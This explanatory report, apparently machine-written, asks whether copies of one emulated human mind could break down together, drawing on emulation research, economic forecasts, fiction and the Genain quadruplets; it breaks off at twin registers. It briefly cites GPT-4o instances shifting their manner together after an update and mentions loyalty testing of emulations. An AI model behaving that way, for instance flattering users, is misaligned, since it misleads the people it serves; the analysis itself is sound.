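# Simultaneous psychological breakdown across copies of one emulated mind

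## What an emulated mind is, and four ways its copies could fail together

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. A laboratory would record the structure of the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the recording, and run the model so that it thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has come close to emulating a human mind, but neuroscientists, economists and philosophers take the idea seriously, partly because software is so easy to copy. An employer with one emulated accountant could quickly start a million copies, each with the same memories, habits and weak points.

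People break down at different times and for different reasons. Copies of one person would have far fewer differences to separate their breakdowns, so they might fail together. No copies exist to observe, so any evidence has to come from partly similar cases, such as identical twins, isolated crews, or computers running the same code. Those cases are of little use until we define "fail" and "together".

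### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the usual definition of an emulated mind. The basic procedure is to scan a particular brain, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The model also needs something to see, hear and act on. *Whole brain emulation*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2013 paper that counts a simulated body and environment among the essential technologies.

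Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics outward results, from an emulation, which mimics the internal causes that produce them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, if the diarist tended to panic but never wrote about it, the language model would have that tendency only by accident, whereas an emulation would have it because the brain did.

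The builders might copy a flaw many times without knowing it was there. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had complete low-level data and knew the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, a laboratory could produce a working mind without being able to explain why it works.

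### How far the work has come

The most visible progress is in mapping. A connectome is a wiring diagram of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain) announced the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain imaged so far at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that human checkers had fully corrected 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in that piece.

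Mapping a brain's wiring is also not enough to produce a mind. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. The problem was still open in 2025, as Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) recounts. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes from the worm that wiring alone does not contain enough information. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

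The San Francisco startup Eon Systems says it has uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, describes how the company took an existing fly connectome, gave every neuron the same simple firing rule, and connected the result to a simulated fly body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the model's size as over 125,000 neurons. Andregg reports 91% accuracy in behaviour and acknowledges two gaps. The original scan did not include the body, so the team had to guess how the brain's commands reach the legs. The connections also never change with experience, so the fly forms no long-term memories. The second gap matters more here, because an emulation without long-term memory cannot be worn down by a year of hardship.

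Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been copied accurately. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington describe a deliberately absurd experiment in which they linked the connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though its brain came from an animal with no legs. If good behaviour can come from the wrong brain, then a program that talks just like a certain person may still lack that person's vulnerabilities, or have others of its own.

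Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a simulation, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, of an entire mouse cortex (the brain's outer layer) with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The builders drew on pooled databases, so the model does not reproduce the cortex of a particular mouse, as an emulation would have to.

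The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. The McGovern Institute's article cites an unattributed estimate that the mouse's wiring diagram alone will take another 10 to 15 years. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student interviewed there, says that scientists have not agreed on what would be "good enough". Zanichelli and colleagues add that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that sets the state of whole circuits. Most psychiatric drugs act on that signalling, so a model without it would be poorly suited to studying depression.

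### Copies, saved states and speed

If the technology worked, the saved state of one emulated mind could be used to start others. We call that saved state a template and each running emulation started from it a copy. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book of forecasts by an economist, describes a new copy as having exactly the same memories and mental habits as its source, with their experiences diverging from then on.

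Copies diverge when they receive different input. Two copies given identical input on perfectly predictable hardware would perform the same calculation, so if one broke down, the other would break down at the same step. Nobody would run a workforce that way, since the second copy would only repeat the first one's work. Useful copies get different tasks and talk to different people. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos to separate emulations too, though each should stay within the range of what the original person might have done under the same disturbances. On this view, that range includes any breakdown a copy has.

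Pausing a copy suspends its experience. Saving it records a state that an operator can restore later. Restoring a saved state undoes whatever happened after the save, but doesn't fix problems that were already there. A copy restored from the template still has the template's weaknesses, and a copy restored from last night's save still has any trouble that had begun by then.

An emulated mind can also run faster than a human one. Its subjective age is the amount of time it has experienced, however much time has passed outside. A mind run at 1,000 times human speed lives 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, in each outside day, and a subjective month takes 43 minutes. If a group of these copies broke down one after another over a subjective month, a human manager could miss the whole sequence during a lunch break. A supervisor running at the copies' speed would see the breakdowns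 spread over a month and have time to respond. Anyone who claims that copies fail "at the same time" therefore has to specify whose time they mean and how long a window they allow.

### What counts as a breakdown

In this report, a breakdown is a disturbance of thought, mood or behaviour severe enough that a mind can no longer do what it normally does. An emulated accountant has broken down if it is weeping too much to finish a column of figures, spends every hour checking the same column, or is certain that the figures are messages. The standard is what that particular mind normally does, which may differ from what an average person does.

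The definition excludes some failures. A power cut that stops every copy in a building is not a psychological breakdown, because it doesn't disturb the copies' thinking. A copy that considers its job, judges it wrong and refuses to do it has not broken down either. It is hard to tell whether a person is unable or unwilling to do something, and it would be no easier with copies.

A psychiatric diagnosis is a poor test of whether copies have broken down. Diagnostic criteria usually require symptoms to last for a minimum time, such as two weeks for a major depressive episode or six months of disturbance for schizophrenia. A copy started in the morning for one task and deleted that evening could not meet either requirement, even if it spent the whole day in terror. Many criteria also refer to sleep, appetite and weight, which an emulation may have only in simulated form, if at all. Copies might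 also fail together but show different symptoms, with one despairing and another frantic. A count by diagnosis would put them in separate categories and miss that they had all stopped functioning, which is what matters to anyone who depends on them.

### All eventually, or all at once

The claim that every copy will break down at some time is easily confused with the claim that many will do so within the same short window.

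Suppose a firm has 1,000 copies, and each breaks down exactly once in 1,000 days. If the breakdowns are evenly spread, the firm loses one worker a day, and a small reserve covers the loss. If they all happen on day 400, the firm has no workers that day and no breakdowns on the other 999. The number of breakdowns and each copy's lifetime risk are the same in both cases, so a single copy's history doesn't show whether the breakdowns were spread out or simultaneous.

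Evidence that all copies will eventually break down is therefore not yet evidence that they will all break down at once. A fatal weakness in the template affects how many copies fail in total, but not necessarily when they fail. Conversely, a sudden shock might disable a third of the copies in an hour and never affect the rest, so many can fail at once even if most never fail. The exception is when copies start together and live for only an hour. Any that break down must do so within that hour, so if all of them eventually break down, they do so at once. This exception could be important, since Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

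Simultaneous breakdowns are much worse than isolated ones because they can also disable the minds that would have helped. In an ordinary workforce, colleagues cover for whoever is ill, and the people who treat the sick are mostly well. If copies of a few minds do most of the work, the colleague who would step in, the technician who would restore a saved state and the manager who would call the technician may all come from the same template as the copy that failed. Healthy minds also have to stop work that depends on the failed copies. A new copy started from the template may break down too.

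However, software can recover in ways that people cannot. If the cause has passed, an operator could restore a million copies from yesterday's save and lose only a day. For the employer, that is far milder than a million human breakdowns, though the copies may have suffered before they were restored. How bad a simultaneous failure would be therefore depends a good deal on whether its cause is still present when the copies are restored, and on whether anyone can still restore them.

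### Four routes to failing together

The emulated accountant can illustrate all four kinds of failure. Suppose the original once became deeply depressed after some months of working alone, and never connected the two. Every copy has the same susceptibility to isolation. This is a *shared vulnerability*, a weakness in the template and therefore in every copy started from it.

Now suppose all the copies learn at the same time that the accountant's daughter has died. Each copy remembers her, loves her, and has just lost her. The news is a *shared stressor*, an outside event or condition that reaches many copies at once. It can affect them all even if they don't know about one another.

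A *shared clock* can make copies fail together without any news reaching them. If the firm starts all its copies at nine on a Monday, runs them at the same speed and gives each a solitary office, they will all reach their hundredth day alone at the same moment. The trigger can be the time since the start, as here, or a date, such as the anniversary of a death.

The remaining route is *contagion*, in which symptoms or behaviour spread from one mind to another through seeing, hearing or communicating. For example, one copy comes to suspect that the office is a test and the accounts are fake, and explains its reasoning to the copy at the next desk. The second copy thinks the same way, so it finds the argument just as persuasive.

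In practice, the four routes usually act together. Shared vulnerability determines which copies can fail, but not when, so it can't explain a simultaneous breakdown by itself. A million copies prone to depression in isolation might become depressed at very different times, depending on their work and their company. The other three routes can make those failures coincide, but they often require a vulnerability too. A hundredth day alone, for example, would not trouble a mind that likes being alone. Only a very severe stressor could cause breakdowns without a shared vulnerability, and it would presumably break copies of other templates as well. The routes could also act in sequence, with long isolation wearing all the copies down by the same date, bad news then breaking the weakest few hundred, and their distress spreading to the rest.

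An operator could in principle tell these routes apart. If copies that cannot communicate still fail together, contagion is not the explanation. If copies started at different times also fail at different times, in the same order and at the same intervals, the cause is probably a clock that runs from the start. If copies of an unrelated template come through the same week unharmed, the operator has reason to suspect something in the first template. Nobody can run these experiments on emulated people, but rough versions of some of them have already happened with other things.

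Identical quadruplets and twins test shared vulnerability, and research on how identical minds grow apart tests how long that vulnerability stays shared. Isolated crews test whether the time since isolation began can act as a shared clock on human morale. Computers that failed on a leap second, or when an internal counter ran out, show a shared clock acting without any psychology involved. Outbreaks of illness without a physical cause test contagion between people, and AI agents that pick up behaviour from their own copies test it between near-identical minds. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o tests a fault in the template itself, because its many instances changed their manner together after an update in April 2025. No case is devoted to the shared stressor, but several of the cases include one, usually as the event that started the trouble.

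## Forecasts of societies of copied minds, and what they say about mental illness

Several writers have tried to predict what a society of copied minds would be like. Most focus on wages, loyalty or engineering and mention mental illness only in passing. Their forecasts are still relevant to simultaneous breakdown, because its likelihood depends on how many copies share a template, how old the copies are, and how long each one runs.

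### A workforce drawn from a thousand people

The most detailed forecast is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (revised edition, 2018). Hanson expects most emulated workers to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the available jobs. An employer could copy the best candidate as cheaply as the second best, so the second best would struggle to find work. The population would number many billions, perhaps trillions. If ten billion copies were made in equal numbers from 1,000 people, there would be ten million copies of each person.

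A breakdown of one person's copies would then remove only 0.1% of the workforce, but those copies would probably do similar work. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson expects all the workers in a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. Cooling pipes fill about half of the built volume in the cities he imagines, and losing that 0.1% could leave such a city with no one who knew how to mend them.

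Hanson also expects employers to copy whole teams at once. In what Hanson calls mass-labour markets, the members of a team start together, socialise mostly with one another, almost never split up, and end or retire together. They would be alike in age but differ in how they think, so what upset one member might not upset the others. That protects a single team, but it does much less for an employer who makes 10,000 copies of the team, because relationships get copied too. If the manager and the accountant have begun to hate each other before the team is copied, all 10,000 teams start with the same feud at the same stage.

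Most copies would not last long enough for a feud. At any one time, most would be what Hanson calls spurs, which start with the workday and end (or retire to a much slower speed) by its close. Many would do a single task lasting about a subjective hour. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) quotes the explanation that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need a break every hour or two. Employers would fit the task to that limit. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's work takes 3.6 seconds of outside time, so a thousand generations of spurs could run in an outside hour. Spurs would be safe from any disturbance that takes a week to develop, but one that develops within the hour could affect many generations before a human noticed.

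Hanson thinks emulated workers would be happier, more composed and less neurotic than people today. Employers would choose such people, and he expects older minds to be calmer. If a worker became depressed or lovesick, the employer might go back to a version saved before the problem appeared instead of attempting a cure. Hanson calculates that emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes, or about 105,000 times a subjective year, so the employer would have many versions to choose from.

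Restoring a copy from an earlier save helps only if the cause of its breakdown has gone, and a copy worn down by its job would return to the same job. Restoring could also make later breakdowns happen closer together. Suppose 1,000 solitary copies of our accountant started on different dates, and so become depressed on different dates. If the firm replaces them all with one healthy save on the same morning, they will share a starting point and may next become depressed at about the same time. The firm would avoid this by restoring each copy at a different time, from that copy's own earlier saves.

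One feature of Hanson's forecast is more reassuring. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and a clan could advise its members from the experience of millions of near-identical lives. A copy would know, for example, that others like it had become depressed after three months alone. This advice depends on some copies having had the experience first, so a clan whose members all start on the same day would have no older copies to learn from.

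Hanson's picture of the economy assumes that other forms of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That now looks unlikely, because software not based on brain scans already does a good deal of skilled office work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse. Copied people may therefore never be most of the workforce. But even if there were only a million of them, they could all be copied from the same template and started on the same date, so they might still break down at the same time.

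### Whether minds would expire at the same age

Hanson does expect emulated workers to have to retire within a few subjective centuries, because they could no longer compete with younger ones. Under the heading "Fragility", *The Age of Em* describes the brain as one of many complex systems that grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings.

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to a new one. He sees this pattern in brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered the open-source software that runs much of the internet as a counterexample, since it has stayed useful through years of change. A commenter on Hanson's blog, in *Can you think of exceptions?*, objected that mental decline in old age is biological, like the decline of muscle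 or liver, and that neural networks do not seem to rot as hand-written programs do. Hanson was still arguing that large programs inevitably rot in a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. There is little evidence about minds either way, because no human has lived much past 120.

Even if Hanson is right, fragility does not make all copies unusable at the same age. Adaptation wears the mind out, and it depends on what a copy has done as well as how long it has run. A copy that spends a century preparing one kind of tax return would presumably lose flexibility in different ways from one that changes career every decade. Retirement also depends on competition. A 150-year-old worker may be employable until a better-trained 60-year-old appears, and Hanson expects the most productive age to vary by job.

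Growing inflexible is not a breakdown either, because an inflexible accountant can still do the accounts it has always done, and its employer can foresee the decline and train a successor. When a mass-labour team retires on schedule, many workers leave at once, but no one is surprised.

The main danger would be a hidden loss of flexibility followed by a sudden change. A million copies might do the same work for 200 subjective years and still do it perfectly well, but all fail to cope when a new tax code comes into force. Age would have made them all vulnerable, and the new code would be the stressor they share.

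The faster the copies run, the closer together they fail in outside time, even if they fail at different subjective ages. At 1,000 times human speed, 200 subjective years take 73 days. If the copies' useful lives ended over a spread of 20 subjective years, the first and last would fail within about a week of each other in outside time.

### Restarting from the best hour

Carl Shulman, then a visiting researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to stop copies from ageing or drifting in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Because people work much better at some times than at others, an operator could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that moment and delete it when the task was done. If a task needed preparation,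 a copy would first learn the material, and the operator would save its new state and start the working copies from there. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour.

The scheme needs minds that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that competition would favour such groups. To check the members' motives, an operator could put copies through "exhaustive psychological testing", stage situations for them, and inspect their software directly. The operator could then start any number of copies with those verified motives, and delete each copy before experience changed them.

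Starting every copy from the same mental state and running it for only an hour would remove several causes of breakdown. An hour is too short for the effects of a hundred days alone or the inflexibility that might develop over two centuries, and it leaves little time to pick up a delusion from a colleague. The operator would also gain more experience of one mental state than anyone has had of a human being. A fault that appeared in one ordinary working hour in 10,000 would show up almost at once.

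If a million independent one-hour tests produce no breakdowns, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three per million hours. With ten million copies at work, that allows up to 30 breakdowns an hour. These would happen one by one, and the operator could easily deal with them by deleting and replacing the affected copies.

However, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work. The operator can learn very little from the million clean results about how the copies will react to an event that no tester thought to stage. Every copy meets that event in the same mental state, with the same night's sleep and the same last thought before the save. In an ordinary workforce, some people would be rested, others would be tired, and some would have met something similar before, so their reactions would vary. Shulman's scheme is designed to remove that variety.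 If the operator replaces the failed copies, the new ones come from the same save and meet the same event.

The tests Shulman describes are also meant to measure loyalty, so a perfectly loyal mind could pass them and still be close to a breakdown. More testing for sanity would help, but it would have the same difficulty with events nobody foresees.

Reusing a fixed save can even expose copy after copy to the same stressor. Suppose a firm saved our accountant at its best, a week before the accountant's daughter died. Every copy started from that save believes the daughter is alive. The firm can hide her death and hope that no client mentions it, or it can tell each new copy, which repeats the stressor every hour for as long as the firm uses the save.

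Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a single version would be too costly. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Economic pressure would therefore produce many trained versions. This offers some protection against simultaneous breakdown, since a state of mind acquired in training for one job would be absent from copies trained for others. But specialists descended from one person would all keep that person's older weaknesses, such as a fear from childhood.

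One of Shulman's suggestions would protect better. Shulman imagines rival states enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams, with a member from each side's superorganism and a separate way for each member to raise the alarm. The states would mix the teams because they distrust each other, but a mixed team would also be likely to have someone left to raise the alarm if all the copies of one template broke down.

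### When a dangerous change pays

Shulman's most direct warning about mental illness concerns experiments that programmers could run on emulations, altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. The experimenter would then delete the damaged emulations and copy the more productive ones.

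Some changes might raise both productivity and the risk of insanity, and Shulman argues that competition could force everyone to adopt them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a change raises output by 10% but creates a 1% chance each subjective year that all the altered copies break down and the firm loses a full year's output. The expected loss is about 1.1% of normal output, less than the 10% gain, so a firm that refuses the change will lose business to firms that adopt it. Over 100 subjective years, which take 37 days at 1,000 times human speed, the chance of at least one mass breakdown is 63%.

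The firm also leaves the harm to everyone else out of its calculations. If competing firms buy the same alteration, their workers may fail together, and nobody can hire replacements from a rival. Hanson allows for only a limited set of useful "tweaks", because brains are too poorly understood to redesign. This limit makes such alterations rarer but also makes everyone more likely to adopt the same ones.

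### From brains in general to one tested person

Roman Krzanowski, a philosopher in Kraków, and Jacob Krzanowski, a psychiatrist in London, ask whether an emulation would be open to mental illness at all. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, answer yes, from three premises:

1. Everything the mind does is something the brain does.
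2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders.
3. A whole brain emulation, by definition, replicates the functions of the brain it models.

They conclude that an emulation will have the same natural tendency toward mental disorders as the original brain. They limit the argument to brains without a diagnosed disorder, since an exact copy of a disordered brain would obviously be disordered too.

The premises are plausible, though the third describes an ideal. Krzanowski and Krzanowski assume, following Sandberg and Bostrom, that an emulation need not reproduce every function of the body. An underactive thyroid can cause depression, so an emulation with no simulated thyroid might escape one cause of depression that its original had.

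The second premise is harder to apply to a particular person. The paper supports it with surveys in which 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020 and 5.6% had a serious one. Those figures would be the same whether everybody had a 21% chance of being ill each year or 21% of people were always ill and the rest never were. They show that human brains can become disordered, but not how likely this is for one adult whom an employer has picked for steadiness and tested at length. That person might have a tenth of the average risk, or a high risk of an illness that nothing has yet triggered. Records of identical twins, who share much less than copies would, give some idea of how much a person's risk depends on what they start with.

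An employer who hires a million different people can expect something near the average rate of mental illness, because the vulnerable and the resilient balance out. If the employer instead makes a million copies of one person, every copy has that person's risk. Choosing a resilient person would give a healthier workforce than any in history, but choosing a vulnerable one would put all million copies at high risk.

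Choosing whom to scan may also be harder than it sounds. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of young people, who are better able to learn. Unlike a healthy 50-year-old, a healthy 18-year-old has not yet lived through the years in which schizophrenia and bipolar disorder usually begin. If a million copies of that 18-year-old started together, they would go through those years together.

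The argument also doesn't cover timing, so even a complete proof that emulations can fall ill would not show whether they would do so simultaneously.

### Faults in the emulator

Krzanowski and Krzanowski note that an emulation's makers will introduce flaws, a second source of disorder, and that some of these flaws may look like mental illness. They don't develop this point. Charl Linssen and Randal Koene (2025) of the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes research on emulation, take it further in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They argue that builders will always have to choose between accuracy and cost.

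If the software that traces the wiring in a brain scan misses some connections, the emulation may lose memories, as a person with amnesia does. Builders can simplify each model neuron by dividing it into fewer parts, and can store each quantity with fewer digits. They must also choose the length of the time steps in which the simulation advances. Halving the step typically doubles the amount of calculation, but if the steps are too long, simulated neurons fire in synchrony when they should not, an error that fades as the steps get shorter. In a living brain, excessive synchrony is typical of an epileptic seizure. Nobody knows how much false synchrony an emulated mind could tolerate.

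Linssen and Koene warn that cheaper emulations might predispose people to known mental disorders or produce new ones that do not occur in nature. They add that running for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage an emulation. If so, copies that started together on the same cheap system would accumulate damage together, because they would all have been running for the same length of time.

A fault in the emulator could affect every mind that runs on it, whereas a weakness in one template affects only that person's copies. Even an economy that draws on 1,000 carefully chosen people could therefore share a single vulnerability. An emulator fault would also mislead an investigator who used an unrelated template for comparison, because both groups would fail and the cause would look like an outside event. Linssen and Koene mention a better check, which is to run the same model with different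 settings and compare the results. If the breakdowns stop when the time steps get shorter, the emulator is probably at fault.

Variety among emulators would limit the damage. Linssen and Koene expect competing companies to make different compromises, but they also foresee monopolies, and customers who cannot switch because their emulation depends on one company's hardware. They object to monopoly because of its effect on prices and choice, and the danger of simultaneous breakdown is another reason to avoid it.

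Linssen and Koene recommend a large battery of tests, from the firing patterns of neurons to memory, planning and social skill, which they call necessary but not sufficient. The tests measure how closely the emulation matches the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. Likewise, a good emulation of someone who breaks down under isolation should do the same. Linssen and Koene also see a case for testing immediately after the upload, before new experience changes the person. Testing then would measure the copying fairly, but it would miss any fault that takes a subjective year to do harm.

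### Inputs that nobody knew the mind needed

Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, thinks emulated minds would not last long enough for such faults to matter. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado reasons that humans evolved to live as foragers and are already poorly suited to sitting indoors at desks, and puts severe depression at 15% of people in developed countries. Losing the body would be a much bigger change than moving from foraging to the office, so Dourado expects a much worse result. Engineers could simulate sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet, but for each factor they controlled there would be "perhaps thousands we have never considered".

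The argument depends on foragers having been less depressed, which Dourado does not show. The size of the change is also debatable. A change in surroundings affects a brain only through the signals that reach it, and the signals reaching an emulation in a convincing virtual office might differ much less from an office worker's than an office worker's do from a forager's.

Hanson could also reply that employers would select people who cope well, and that emulations would have virtual bodies in comfortable surroundings, without hunger, illness or dirt. These replies are only partly convincing. Employers can easily select people who cope well in human bodies, but that is not evidence that those people would cope without one. And, as Dourado objects, the designers of a virtual body can supply only the inputs they know about.

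Testing is a better reply, because the testers would not need to know what was missing. They could run emulations of many people, see who stayed well, and copy only those. At 1,000 times human speed, a trial covering 50 subjective years would take 18 days. At human speed it would take 50 years, so an employer in a hurry might test for only one year. Such a trial would also be an awful thing to do to the people who failed it.

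If Dourado is entirely right, there will be no mass breakdown of workers, since nobody would deploy a million copies of a mind that went mad in its first week. A milder version of the argument is more worrying. If minds need some unknown input but can go without it for two years, an emulation would pass a one-year trial, and the employer would copy it a million times. Scurvy once affected sailors in a similar way. They could leave port in good health, on a diet that nobody knew was deficient, and fall ill a few months later. Sailors on the same voyage fell ill within a similar period, though not on the same day, because they had all stopped getting enough vitamin C at the same time.

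### Two stories

Novelists described these ideas concretely before most forecasters did. The prologue of Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) follows an emulation made from the fifth scan of a man named Paul Durham. The emulations from the first four scans each shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. Durham reran them hundreds of times in different surroundings, but they never wanted to stay. The fifth also tries to leave and discovers that Durham has disabled the exit. In the novel, 15% of emulations of old or dying people choose to end themselves, usually within hours, while all emulations of healthy young people do.

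Each copy is set off by discovering that it is the copy, which happens at about the same point after each start. Had Durham started a thousand at once, they would presumably all have gone within the same quarter of an hour. Because they run 17 times slower than a human brain, that would have been just over four hours of outside time. It is less clear whether they break down, since the fifth panics but then calms down and decides that it does not want to be there, which is closer to a refusal. Egan's story raises a difficulty for Hanson, who expects copies to accept their situation because they will remember having agreed to it, since Durham's copies remember agreeing and are not comforted by it.

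The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, imitates an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain. With ideal care, the emulation develops early-onset dementia at 59. Under heavier workloads, it tends to develop more serious mental illnesses within one or two subjective years. These figures are invented, and qntm later wrote an essay called "'Lena' Isn't about Uploading". *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (vm70, 2023) accepts that essay's account of the story's themes. But unlike most of the forecasts, the story has copies of the same mind break down at different ages depending on how their owners treat them. If a firm gave half its copies light work and half heavy work, the heavily worked copies could fall ill decades earlier in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would fall ill within about 9 to 18 hours of starting.

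## The Genain quadruplets and the twin registers

In these stories, the writer decides when the copies break down. The nearest real case is the Genain quadruplets, identical sisters who all developed schizophrenia, an illness that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. They had the same genes and parents, but they fell ill at different times and with very different outcomes.

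### Four sisters in Lansing

The sisters were born in Lansing, Michigan, in 1930. Thousands of people wrote to the local newspaper to suggest names, according to Literary Hub's *How Audrey Clare Farley Rewrote the Story of the Genain Quadruplets*. In a memoir quoted in Lansing City Pulse's *A house of horrors*, one sister recalls that their parents put up a sign offering visitors a look at the children for 25 cents. The girls did nearly everything together. When their school held one of them back in fifth grade, all four repeated the year, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Born famous*.

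The quadruplets grew up in a violent home. *Hereditary Madness?*, an article on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, retells the family history from the researchers' book. The father drank heavily, threatened to murder his wife and daughters, and never let the girls play with other children after school. All four girls suffered sexual violence. Their father often singled out the youngest for punishment, and their mother considered the first- and third-born the clever pair.

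From 1955 to 1958, a team led by the psychologist David Rosenthal studied the family at the US National Institute of Mental Health. To hide the sisters' identity, the team called them Nora, Iris, Myra and Hester, in order of birth, after the institute's initials, NIMH. The invented surname, Genain, comes from the Greek for "dire birth".

### When each sister broke down

Three of the sisters first entered hospital at 22, 23 and 24, and the fourth more than ten years later, according to a case history published by Oxford University Press. Farley, the family's biographer, writes that they lost touch with the world in the order they were born, as quoted in New York Journal of Books' *Girls and Their Monsters*. The hospital admissions don't quite follow that order, because Hester, the last born, was admitted at 24, well before one of her older sisters.

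Hospital admission is a poor measure of when someone broke down, because it also depends on whether the family can cope at home. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Schizophrenia and Other Psychotic Disorders* reports that three of the sisters had been in hospital by their early twenties and that the fourth already had symptoms. All four therefore developed symptoms within a few years of one another, but their first admissions were spread over more than a decade.

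Even one sister's breakdown is hard to date. At 19, Nora developed phobias and compulsions about telephones and catching tuberculosis. At 20 she had crying spells and constant tiredness. At 21 she could no longer cope with work and left her job, though a colleague who received letters from her found them perfectly rational. She entered hospital at 22, in a panic and thinking that people were talking about her and walking on her. By the definition used here, she broke down at 21, when she could no longer do her normal work, but her decline had begun two years earlier. In a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, the three years from the first phobias to the hospital would take about 26 hours.

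The sisters' later lives differed more than their first symptoms did. Myra left hospital after one episode, married, worked and had two children. Nora went in and out of hospital and barely coped in between. Iris had longer stays and periods of severe withdrawal. Hester got steadily worse and remained in hospital.

Researchers examined the sisters again in 1981, when they were 51. *The Genain Quadruplets 25 years later* (1984) describes the course of each woman's illness and a search for biochemical abnormalities. On tests of attention, Nora and Iris had improved since the 1950s, but Myra, always the healthiest, had got worse on several. The researchers thought medication had probably helped Nora and Iris, and that Myra may have declined because she was taking too much. By the next follow-up, in 1996, Iris had dementia. The other three were performing better than in the 1950s, according to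 a project summary from the National Institute of Mental Health.

The Genain quadruplets shared one genome but responded differently to similar drugs, because they were in different states when they took them. An operator who finds a treatment that restores one copy can't assume it will restore the rest.

### One in 1.5 billion, or one in six

Rosenthal estimated that identical quadruplets who all develop schizophrenia would occur once in 1.5 billion births. Macmillan's chapter cites another estimate from Rosenthal's book, which puts the odds of all four falling ill at about one in six. The two figures differ by a factor of 250 million because the first is a rate among all births, while the second starts from a set of identical quadruplets.

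The smaller chance, one in 1.5 billion, is the chance that any given birth will produce identical quadruplets who all develop schizophrenia. Most of that rarity comes from the birth itself, since identical quadruplets occur only about once in ten million births. Among sets of identical quadruplets, the chance that all four will be affected is roughly one in 150. That chance is low partly because schizophrenia affects only about 1% of people, so probably none of the four will ever be ill. If one sister is already ill, the chance that the other three will follow is one in six.

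An employer whose first copy has just broken down is in that second position. The other copies already exist, and the first breakdown is evidence of a weakness they may share.

Neither number is a measured frequency, and the Genain family can't be used to estimate one. Psychiatrists studied these sisters because all four were ill. Quadruplets with only one ill sister would have attracted less attention, and healthy quadruplets would have attracted none from psychiatrists.

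The sisters' childhood is a further difficulty. *'Almost nothing is firmly established'*, a history of psychiatric genetics, notes that Rosenthal thought the family so extraordinary that the matching diagnoses were not conclusive proof of a genetic cause. Mad in America points out that there was no control group of four sisters with the same genes and no abuse. This is a serious problem for separating genes from upbringing, but it matters less for copies, which would have the template's upbringing as well as its genes. However, Hester's childhood was worse than Myra's, whereas a million copies of Hester would all remember the same childhood.

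### Counting twins

Twin registers avoid the worst of the selection problem. Researchers start from a list of twins compiled for other reasons, find those who have been treated for an illness (called probands), and then trace their co-twins, whether ill or well.

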